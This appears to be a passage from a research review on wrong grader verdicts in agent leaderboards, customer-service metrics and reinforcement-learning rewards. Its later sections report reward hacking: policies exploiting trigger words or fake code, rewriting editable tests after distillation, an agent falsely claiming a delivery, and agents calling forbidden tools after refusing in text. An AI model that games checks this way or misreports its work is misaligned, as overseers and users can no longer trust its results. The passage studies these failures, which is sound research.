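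All 24 of GPT-4o mini's runs in this condition produced the correct issue and report, but only one met the full requirements, which include a genuine check, compared with 22 of 24 without the forgery. The forgery also reduced the number of runs that met the full requirements from 18 to 9 for GPT-4.1 and from 18 to 16 for GPT-4.1 mini. With a neutral message that offered one more turn, the number for GPT-4o mini was 23. The experiment shows that a false "verified" can stop an agent from checking. It does not show how often an agent would tell a user that failed work had succeeded, because the work itself was correct.

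That rate would also depend on what else the agent could see. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs with the same injected fault can differ in whether later tool calls reveal the true state. If the refund tool returns "success" and the agent has no way to look up the payment, even a careful agent will tell the customer the money is on its way.

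## Wrong verdicts in logs, metrics and leaderboards

If a refund tool wrongly returns "success", the customer reads the false message once, but the status stays in the logs. A company can later count it in a monthly success rate, or use it to compare two models or pick runs for training.

### What a stored verdict leaves out

A stored verdict is often a single word or number, without the evidence (the messages, tool calls and final database state) or the version of the rule that judged it. A reward of 0 can mean that a grader found the work wrong, that the run crashed, or that no grader ran, and a reward of 1 can mean a confirmed success or an approval by default.

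Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, examined the code of 50 popular repositories for evaluating and training agents. None of them reports how many runs failed to complete, raised errors or were missing alongside the headline score. In 31 cases the code drops such runs without a visible count, in 11 it absorbs them into the score, and in 9 it logs them somewhere else. (These add up to 51 because one repository has two scoring paths.)

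How a benchmark treats missing runs can change a comparison. SWE-agent and Agentless, two coding agents that used the same version of GPT-4o, submitted no patch for 50 and 4 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, respectively. The gap between their scores is 15.6 percentage points if missing patches count as failures and 13.3 if they are excluded. Either choice is defensible, but readers can't tell from the two scores alone which one was used. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) avoids this problem by storing failures, infrastructure faults and runs that never started as separate states. For any run it cannot score, it reports a lower bound that assumes failure and an upper bound that assumes success.

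The definition of success can matter even more. Masters and colleagues rescored one set of archived entries to machine-learning competitions. The pass rate was 34.2% when a pass meant beating the median entrant, but 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal. On τ-bench, changing the grader moved scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Episodes that the grader never scored

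In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited two public leaderboards, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) hosted at Princeton University and the τ²-bench leaderboard. Liu worked from their published files and did not run any agents.

HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds, the programs that run a model as an agent. It used Tool-Calling, which was specific to the benchmark, and Generalist, a general-purpose agent. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader could easily conclude from this gap that a general-purpose agent is much less accurate.

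The gap came from how the conversations ended. τ-bench grades an episode only if the agent calls a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human, or if the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. Generalist often sent a closing message and exited. The simulated customer usually did not reply with the marker, and in those episodes the grader never ran and HAL stored a reward of 0. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes and 51% of Generalist's.

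Liu replayed the agents' actions in the benchmark's environment and applied its usual grading rule to the ungraded episodes. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and Tool-Calling's barely changed, which left the two tied overall. Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models, down from eight, but some of the remaining gaps are too small to be conclusive.

Some of the ungraded episodes were clearly false rejections. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and all 23 newly passing episodes contain the required change. But most of the overall gain came from read-only tasks, which even an agent that does nothing can pass. Tool-Calling benefits from the same weakness, so the comparison is fairer than before, but 0.43 is still a poor estimate of how many customers the agent would have helped. According to HAL's *τ-bench (airline,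 original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks also have known problems with their grading or instructions.

Leaving out the ungraded episodes would have created a different error. If the 51% also holds for these 41 tasks, Generalist passed about 59% of the episodes that the grader scored (0.30 / 0.51) and about 27% of the rest (0.13 / 0.49). Bounds like those in *AGIBenchmark* would have run from 0.30 to 0.79, and readers could have seen that the range was too wide to draw a conclusion from.

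### The grader's actions and the doubled costs

τ-bench's grader works out the correct final state by replaying the reference solution in the environment that the agent used. The environment adds these actions to the same list as the agent's, and HAL stored the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records the agent had not called a single tool, yet the list contained the complete reference solution.

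These extra actions do not affect the published accuracy, but they mislead anyone who studies or reuses the runs. If a developer trained a model on the stored actions, some of the examples would come from the grader. A filter that kept only successful runs would also discard the 23 solved episodes that HAL stored as failures.

The first version of Liu's audit also miscounted because of where the grader's reference actions appeared in the record. It counted an episode as graded only if those actions came at the end, so it missed 73 Generalist episodes in which they came in the middle. Liu later posted a correction.

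HAL's costs were wrong for another reason. Its logging software recorded some model calls twice, once for an outer wrapper and once for the call inside it, and HAL added both. Reported usage was exactly double the true amount in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 appeared on the leaderboard at $149.98 but cost $74.99. Because the error affected only some runs, it also changed which agents seemed to offer the best accuracy for their price.

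Before HAL added warnings, each row of its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard showed the accuracy, the cost, the number of runs and a tick if the HAL team had reproduced the result, but not the share of episodes that were graded or the grader's version. The tick did little to guard against these errors, since rerunning faulty code can reproduce the same wrong result.

### Old runs under new graders

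τ²-bench has a command that re-grades saved runs with newer code, so that old and new results are comparable. Liu found that the command can itself introduce errors.

The most severe one affected telecom runs in "solo" mode, where the command checks for one particular agent name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the user's tools, and every replayed call to those tools failed. The command printed warnings but did not stop with an error, and the four scores fell by 59 to 82 points. Liu re-graded another file, from the recognised agent, and got its original score, which suggests that the name check caused the drops.

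A change to the airline tasks had a smaller effect. Release 1.0.0 of τ²-bench revised the criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks. The release notes listed the changes but included no warning that old scores were no longer comparable. When Liu re-graded four older files, 77 of the 800 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The new verdicts reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

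Even a correct, well-announced grading change can alter a ranking. A later release fixed the grading of banking tasks and warned users about comparing scores. When Liu re-graded the results, no pass became a failure, but Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

| Problem | Effect on the figures | Maintainers' response by 3 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ungraded episodes stored as failures | Generalist's accuracy too low | HAL confirmed it and labelled the scores a lower bound |
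| Model calls counted twice | Costs too high in some rows | HAL confirmed it but had not recalculated the costs |
| Grader's actions stored as the agent's | Agent's activity overstated, accuracy unaffected | HAL confirmed it and warned users; τ-bench's maintainers had not replied |
| Telecom files misread | Re-graded scores 59 to 82 points too low | No reply; a fix from an outside contributor was still waiting |
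| Airline criteria revised | Re-graded scores 7 points lower to 2.5 points higher | No reply |

HAL reproduced its three errors within five weeks of Liu's report, but its archived files remain unchanged. A notice on the website won't reach people who have already downloaded the runs or copied a score into a paper.

HAL's ungraded episodes lowered accuracy because the software stored missing grades as failures. If it had stored them as successes, those episodes would have raised accuracy.

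### Success inferred from silence

Some customer-service software uses that opposite default. Fin, an AI agent from the software company Intercom, counts a conversation as a confirmed "resolution" if the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks", and as an assumed one if the customer leaves without asking for more help. Silence for 24 hours after Fin's last answer is enough for an assumed resolution. Intercom charges $0.99 for either kind. According to its pricing page, the charge applies even when a frustrated customer leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person.

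The rule has some safeguards. If Fin's last message was a clarifying question, the customer's silence does not count as a resolution. Intercom also deducts a resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. But according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's more detailed account of the rule, a conversation can count as resolved even after the customer asks for a person. This happens if Fin is set to collect information first and the customer stops replying.

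Intercom then sends resolutions to the payments company Stripe, whose software totals each client's "successful resolutions" for billing. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* distinguishes "hard" resolutions, which customers confirm, from "soft" ones, which Intercom infers when customers leave. A total that combines the two doesn't show how many resolutions customers confirmed.

Independent evidence on how often silence means failure is indirect. Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025) studied chats with human staff at a US telecommunications company in *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*. In 24.4% of conversations, the customer wrote a message while waiting and nothing after an employee joined. A text classifier classified 51.8% of these customers, or 12.6% of all conversations, as having already left. As far as the researchers know, companies count all such customers as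 served. These customers gave up in a queue, so the rate may not apply to an AI agent that answers immediately.

Repeat contacts are another sign that an apparently finished conversation did not solve the problem. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that 43% of 680,676 customer-service chats at Alibaba led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. Humans handled most of the chats, and introducing an AI agent had little effect on the repeat rate, so the 43% is not evidence that AI agents are worse. A company that checks only for customers who return to the same conversation could miss many of these repeat contacts. Some customers may not return at all. In a survey by Gartner (2026), a consultancy, only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

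Even a "thank you" can be misleading. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) examines 70,450 of a fundraising platform's Intercom support conversations. One customer wrote politely about a refund that would not go through, ended with "ok, thanks", and rated the exchange 1 out of 5. If Fin had given the last answer, its rule would probably have recorded a confirmed resolution. Ratings can expose such cases, but customers rated only 5.55% of the conversations.

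The most direct evidence on Fin is anecdotal and more favourable. evidueMaker (2026), in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, asked other Intercom users whether they had matched Fin's resolutions with later emails and calls. Nobody gave a rate, but one user, whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month, had audited the resolutions and typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling. Fin's true error rate may therefore be low for some companies, but it probably depends on how easy their customers' questions are and how they configure Fin.

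### Why averages hide the errors

An average can stay steady while its components change. Suppose a support agent handles 1,000 conversations a month. In May, 200 customers confirm that it helped and 400 go silent. Both groups are counted as resolved, so the reported resolution rate is 60%. An update then makes the agent's answers worse, and in June 100 customers confirm and 500 go silent, which leaves the reported rate at 60%. If all the confirmations are genuine but 10% of the silent customers in May and 30% of those in June still had a problem, the true rate fell from 56% to 45%.

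Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. In Liu's re-grading of the airline runs, 9.6% of verdicts changed, but no model's score moved by more than 7 points. An average error can also differ from the errors in individual runs. HAL's reported costs were 36.5% too high overall, although the costs of most individual runs were either correct or off by a factor of two.

### Fields that would let a reader recover the truth

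Liu recommends publishing the share of episodes that the grader scored, which would have placed "51%" beside Generalist's accuracy. Together with the recommendations of Masters and colleagues and the states in *AGIBenchmark*, this suggests that a stored verdict should come with:

- a status that separates passed, failed, crashed, not graded and approved by default;
- the rule that produced the verdict, and any earlier verdict that it replaced;
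- the versions of the grader and the task data;
- the messages, tool calls and final state, with a label on each action for whether the agent, the simulated user or the grader took it;
- a list of any runs or fields left out of the score.

Liu also proposes putting a file of known errors inside each archive, so that the corrections travel with the data.

Keeping the evidence lets other researchers find false successes without repeating the runs. Masters and colleagues re-examined GAP, a benchmark that tests whether agents refuse harmful requests. Of 4,855 responses whose text GAP had labelled safe, 1,002 (20.6%) also contained a forbidden tool call. In nearly all of these, the agent refused in writing and made the call anyway. The researchers could find these cases because the published file had separate labels for the text and the tool calls.

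In customer service, the evidence of whether a problem was resolved is often in another system. One reply to evidueMaker suggests matching resolved conversations, by customer, with emails, calls and other chats over the next 72 hours and seven days, then reading a sample to separate repeat problems from new ones. If the agent can issue refunds, the comparison should also include billing records, since a refund marked "resolved" that never happened would have no matching payment.

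## What wrong verdicts do when they are used as training rewards

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so a wrong verdict used as a training reward changes the model itself, whereas one in a log misleads the people who read it. Some errors only slow training. Others lower the model's final accuracy, and a few destroy an ability it already had.

### How a verdict becomes an update

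Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method behind DeepSeek-R1, or a close variant. The policy, meaning the model in training, writes several answers to the same problem, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then compares each reward, r, with the rest of the group to get the answer's "advantage", A:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

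The mean and standard deviation come from the group's own rewards. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a group of four answers contains one correct answer, one wrong answer with a trigger (a word or other feature that makes the checker approve it), and two wrong answers without a trigger.

| Answer | Reward from an accurate checker | Advantage | Reward from the faulty checker | Advantage |
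|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong, with the trigger | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

The faulty checker's rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the update reinforces the wrong answer with the trigger as strongly as the correct one. It also reinforces the correct answer less than it would with an accurate checker.

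The error does more damage on hard problems. If none of the four answers is correct, only the one with the trigger gets a reward, and its advantage rises to +1.73. If all four contain the trigger, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

False rejections usually do less harm than false approvals. If the checker rejects every answer in a group, including the only correct one, all the rewards are 0 and the group has no effect. The update discourages a correct answer only when the checker rejects it and approves another answer in the same group.

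### Random errors

The simplest errors to analyse are random ones, which depend on whether an answer is right but not on anything else about it. A wrong answer then earns a reward with probability FPR, and a correct answer with probability TPR. Since J is TPR − FPR, TPR equals FPR + J. If the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, both cases fit into one formula:

expected reward = FPR + J × true reward

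If a checker accepts 95% of correct answers (its TPR) and 10% of wrong ones (its FPR), correct answers earn an average reward of 0.95 and wrong answers earn 0.10. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the 0.10 common to both and leaves the gap of 0.85, which is J (TPR − FPR). Gupta and Joshi point out that scaling by J is exact until GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which adds another factor.

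*Rate or Fate?* uses this result to predict the course of training. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given problem wrongly, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of the model, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer:

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction of learning:

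- If J is above zero, p falls towards 0. Errors slow this down (a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps) but do not change the end point.
- If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving.
- If J is below zero, p rises towards 1 and the policy unlearns what it knew.

The formula also implies that a policy cannot start learning a problem it never answers correctly, because p is then exactly 1 and the rate of change is zero.

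To test these predictions, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the verdicts of the unit tests at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. The model solved about 12.8% of these before training.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
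| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Accuracy moved in the predicted direction at every setting. The claim that errors affect only the speed of learning is less certain, because the run with a J of 0.7 was still 2.2 points behind when training stopped. For a developer with a fixed budget, slower learning means a worse model. Many developers also add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the original model. With this penalty, according to the paper's equations, the policy settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so more training would not close the gap.

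Of the two checkers with a J of 0.3, the one that wrongly approved answers did worse than the one that wrongly rejected them. The σ in the formula may explain this. With a policy that fails 87% of the time, J/σ is about 1.6 for the checker that only rejects wrongly and 0.7 for the one that only approves wrongly. The first checker gives few rewards, so each one stands out from its group. The paper's explanation is instead its formula for the last stage of training, but that formula predicts faster progress for a checker with no false rejections, which is the opposite of what happened.

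J predicts the outcome better for some models than for others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards on a share of the questions. With 40% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% without flips. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

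### The same error rate in different patterns

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, kept the error rate fixed and varied which verdicts were wrong together. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, each with three unit tests. The score is the average reward on 90 other problems, which is mainly the share of tests passed. With accurate verdicts, it rose from 0.49 before training to a peak of 0.900.

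At an error rate of 10%, the peak was 0.891 when errors inverted every verdict in a group at once, 0.864 when they inverted all the verdicts on single answers, and 0.854 when they flipped individual test results.

Inverting whole groups may do less harm because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If the correct rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, inverting them gives 0, 1, 1, 1, and every advantage changes sign but not size. When this happens to one group in ten, the average update is still 80% of the correct one. Errors on single answers change the order within a group, and the resulting updates need not cancel. Plesner and colleagues don't regard this algebra as proof, and they compared the patterns using only two to six runs each.

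With whole-group errors, the score stayed within 1 point of the clean runs at error rates up to 20% and was 2 points lower at 30%. At error rates of 40% and above, it fell much further. These estimates are very uncertain because there were so few test problems and runs. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse than the clean runs to 1.8 points better.

These experiments sampled new errors each time the policy attempted a problem, so errors on one pass could cancel those on another. Hand-written rules repeat the same errors on every pass, so their errors don't cancel in this way.

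### Wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer is one such persistent error. Earlier researchers had reported that a model trained only on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on right answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined 20 of those "wrong" answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the reference listed only one. In other cases, the checker had rejected an equivalent form of the reference answer. A fuller check removed 16.4% of the dataset, so false rejections by an answer checker had helped make wrong training data look harmless.

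Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 12,769 problems that remained, all with wrong references. Its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with correct references, depending on the benchmark. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

The wrong references were the model's own earlier mistakes, so the policy could easily reproduce them. It earned 149% more reward than the policy trained with correct references. A developer watching only the training reward would have taken this for faster learning.

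These results are hard to explain with J alone. On a problem with a wrong reference, a correct answer never earns a reward, so J is zero or negative and the theory predicts the policy will get worse or stay the same. But after training, the policy's first attempts at new problems were slightly more accurate. It had probably learned to present answers in the right format, which helps on any problem, while learning a particular wrong answer helps on only one. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as references, answers rarely matched them and J was close to zero, yet accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's.

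Human errors also cause this damage. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions and matching database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. Adjusting the training update for the known error rate did not reliably restore the lost accuracy.

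### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A policy can learn to trigger a checker error that depends on the text of its answer, such as the presence of a particular word, but it cannot learn to trigger a random one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of text-dependent errors by building faulty rules into an otherwise perfect checker.

The task was arithmetic with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the exact answer, so the researchers could track the oracle reward, the score a perfect checker would give, throughout training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four answers to each problem, and tested each trained model on 500 new problems.

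| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
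| Approves answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of random errors and false rejections as a delay. That fits Qwen3, which ended within 4 points of its score with the accurate checker in all four cases. It fits OLMo3 less well, since random false rejections left it 13.5 points behind.

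The rules that wrongly approved answers did much more harm. With the 10% tolerance, the policy soon learned to give approximate answers. By about step 50, the checker approved nearly every wrong answer, so the rewards within each group were equal and learning stalled. The "Certainly" rule also led to a plateau, with accuracy stuck below the level an accurate checker would allow. The policy opened with the word and then usually worked through the sum properly, but getting better at the sum brought little extra reward.

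The rule for "python" caused a collapse in which the policy stopped doing the arithmetic. Instead of its usual working, it wrote something that looked like Python code, followed by a made-up output. For the sum above, it gave −33.0534, while the right answer is 79.637. The checker approved this kind of response every time.

The rule only added approvals, so the checker still approved every correct answer. J was therefore 1 minus the false positive rate and never fell below zero in these runs. According to *Rate or Fate?*, training should at worst have stalled. But that theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to earn a reward, which isn't true when a trigger gets some of them approved. If ordinary working is right 20% of the time, it earns an average reward of 0.2, while writing fake code earns 1. The policy will move towards fake code even if fake code is so rare at first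 that J is close to 1.

A policy can also learn to avoid false rejections. In one test, the checker rejected every answer in English, so at first almost no correct answer earned a reward. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3 learned to repeat certain English words that caused the language detector to misidentify its answers. Both models then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual. A deployer could not tell from the accuracy figures that the model had stopped answering in normal English.

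### Why the starting error rate is a poor guide

To explain why some triggers cause a plateau and others a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's "conditional advantage" as the average advantage, calculated from true rewards, of the answers that contain it. A positive value means that these answers tend to be better than the rest of their group. In the earlier group of four, the trigger appears in one wrong answer, so its conditional advantage is −0.58. If it had appeared only in the correct answer, the value would have been +1.73.

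The researchers trained a separate policy for each of 51 three-token phrases, with a checker that approved any answer containing the phrase. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. They give four examples:

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
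| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

These results depend on both a phrase's frequency and its conditional advantage. The first two phrases were about equally common, and "reason step by" and "let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage, yet the results differed within each pair. A common phrase that goes with bad answers causes a collapse. In this case the policy repeated the instructions, which include "reason step by step", and never gave an answer. A rarer phrase that goes with bad answers tends to disappear before the policy can exploit it. Phrases that go with good answers become more common as those answers do, until nearly every answer earns a reward and accuracy stops rising.

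A lower error rate at the start can lead to a worse result. The researchers halved the range of the rule that approved near misses, so that it accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. The new rule approved fewer wrong answers at first, but accuracy ended lower than with the original rule, especially for OLMo3. This was probably because the policy learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

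The same rule can also badly harm one model and leave another unaffected. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had more training in following instructions, never wrote the word "python" in this task, so the rule involving that word had no effect on it. The rule for near misses harmed this model more than the other two and made it collapse at most of the tolerances tested.

The trigger's reliability also matters. When the rule for "python" applied only 80% of the time, training was much slower, but accuracy did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the rule and learned almost as well as with an accurate checker.

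Using a trusted checker for some of the steps can reduce the damage. With the rules that caused plateaus, using one on every tenth step was enough to keep accuracy rising. With the rule for "python", this only slowed the collapse, and the researchers had to use the trusted checker on every second step to prevent it. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty checker then approved everything, so it had no effect and the policy learned only from the trusted steps.

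The main results held across three repeated runs, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3. But the researchers chose the triggers themselves and used one simple task. Conditional advantage is also hard to use as a warning, because calculating it requires a trusted checker and a trigger the developer already knows about.

### Faulty tests that inflated the reward without measurable harm

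Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors in tests that developers actually use. Rajan, in an audit of coding tasks, had called for an experiment comparing training on weak tests with training on repaired ones, using equal computing power. After fixing the main predictions and the analysis, Zhang ran such an experiment on MBPP.

One set of policies earned rewards for passing MBPP's original tests (about three per problem), and the other for passing a stricter suite of about 105 tests per problem. Each set had five runs. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training problems, the starting model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct) and the 400 training steps.

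The policies trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than the others. On 292 new problems, scored with strict tests, they were 0.20 points behind. Zhang had decided beforehand that a gap below 1.5 points was acceptable, and the upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval for the gap was 0.75 points. The original tests therefore exaggerated the policies' progress but did little measurable harm to their ability.

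Many of the extra rewards went to incorrect code. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the strict ones, and judged 47.6% of them wrong (interval 36% to 61%). Most of the others had failed because of faults in the strict tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or time limits. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one approved program, every approved program failed the strict tests, so training reinforced only such programs in those groups.

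The policies did not learn to produce more of the rewarded mistakes as training continued, even in a follow-up with twice as many steps. On nine of the 11 recurring errors Zhang checked, the untrained models already gave the same wrong outputs. In the most common case, the 55 programs Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different. Training seems to have rewarded mistakes the models were already making, without teaching them new ones.

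These errors probably had a different effect from the "python" rule because they do not transfer from one problem to another. A bug that gets past the three tests for one problem does not help on the next, while fake code earned a reward on every sum. The lists of train labels that Helff and colleagues studied also work on every puzzle of their kind, and those shortcuts increased during training. Zhang's policies also kept earning rewards for correct programs, while Zhu and Kang's earned nothing for a right answer when the reference was wrong.

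The result has limits. Training improved accuracy on the new problems by only about 2 points with either set of tests, so there was little improvement for the weak tests to reduce. The upper limit on the gap, 0.75 points, would be more than a third of that improvement. On the new problems whose original tests were weak, the policies trained on the original tests ended 1.6 points behind, but most of this gap came from five problems, and two other model families did not clearly reproduce it. The main measurements held for both of those families. All three models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might find shortcuts that these could not.

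A quick check before training predicted which problems would attract false rewards. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the strict ones. On the training problems the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the strict tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

### Exploits inherited from training examples

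A false success can also affect a model before reinforcement learning begins. Developers often train a model first on another model's answers, a step called distillation, and they choose the answers that have a stored verdict of success.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when some of those verdicts are wrong. A model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It receives one file for the solution and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can therefore earn a reward by solving the problem, changing the numbers or the target, or rewriting the test so that it always passes. A separate calculation, hidden from the model, checks whether it solved the original problem.

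The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but about 1.2% of these solutions, or fewer than 200, had passed by using an exploit. They trained several models on this set and then used reinforcement learning, with the editable test as the main reward.

Without distillation, only two of eight models learned to exploit the test. After distillation, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not exploited the test before, did so in 80% to 90% of their answers at the peak of training and in over 96% in the final evaluation. As the exploits increased, the models solved fewer problems honestly. When the researchers removed the exploits from the examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, the model almost never exploited the test and solved about 78% of the problems.

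The examples also affected which exploit the models used. After distillation, Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which discovered exploits through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach.

Llama-3.1-8B almost never exploited the test, even after distillation, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B did so in fewer than 20% of its answers. The smaller model's low rate seems to have depended on the share of exploits among the examples, not their number. When the researchers fixed the set at 2,000 examples and raised the share of exploits to 5%, 10% or 20%, Llama-3.2-3B eventually exploited the test about 80% of the time at every share, and started sooner at the larger ones. The 5% set contained only 100 exploits, fewer than the original set.

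The cheating carried over to other programming tasks. On the HumanEval benchmark, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's passing solutions that a monitoring model flagged as cheating rose from 4% to 41%. The flagged solutions typically contained the answers to the visible tests, a different method from rewriting the test file. The increase is large, but the exact figures are uncertain because the monitor's labels agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels.

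### Does the kind of error matter more than its rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of an error matters more than how often it occurs. Egashira and colleagues provide the clearest support, because they compare errors using the same task, model and number of training steps. Randomly approving half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 3.4 points, while approving any answer that contained "python" lowered it by 85 points.

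The error rate still matters within each kind of error. Zhu and Kang found that the loss grew with every increase in the share of wrong references, and the "python" rule did little harm when it applied only half the time. In *Countdown-Code*, models began to cheat sooner when more of their examples contained exploits.

If the policy can trigger an error, the error rate also changes during training. A rule can approve very few wrong answers at the start and nearly all of them later, so a test on the original model's answers would miss the problem. Measuring the rate again during training would catch it, but would not show how bad the outcome will be. Both versions of the rule for near misses ended up approving almost every wrong answer, yet the one-sided version did more harm. The survey's claim is therefore most convincing as a warning about error rates measured before training.

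The survey compares the direction of results across studies but not the size of the effects, because the studies differ in their models, tasks and training methods. It also depends heavily on the Qwen family of models, which were used in 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy.

Qwen models can improve for reasons unrelated to the reward. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One possible reason is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. It could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. If so, some experiments with Qwen make training look more tolerant of bad rewards than it is.

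Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under random errors that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated, but it resisted the exploits that two Qwen models of similar size picked up from their examples, so other models are not simply more fragile than Qwen models. OLMo3 showed that triggers can cause a plateau or a collapse outside the Qwen family too.

The evidence is thinnest for agents, though Gupta and Joshi slightly overstate this when they write that no studies yet examine how errors in checking agents' work affect training. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that an agent trained on 3,500 tasks picked at random from an unfiltered collection scored clearly lower on average than the paper's main model. Some checkers in that collection rewarded agents for using leaked answers, and others rejected correct work. The two models probably also trained on different tasks, so the comparison does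 not show how much of the gap came from the checkers. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) trains agents with a judge that decides from the screen whether a task is complete, and it treats the judge's mistakes as random noise. The mistakes would not be random if an agent learned to make the screen look finished.

A checker can also judge the work correctly and still fail to discourage a false completion claim. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent had to deliver audio clips and a tool rejected its first attempt. One agent apologised for the error, and the other told the user that it had delivered the clips. Both later got permission and completed the delivery, and both received full reward because the checker tested only the final state. With equal rewards, GRPO gives the two runs equal advantages, so the update does not favour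 the honest reply. *EnvOpt* presents this as a single case and does not measure whether training on such rewards makes false claims more common.

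## Rule-based and learned verifiers compared

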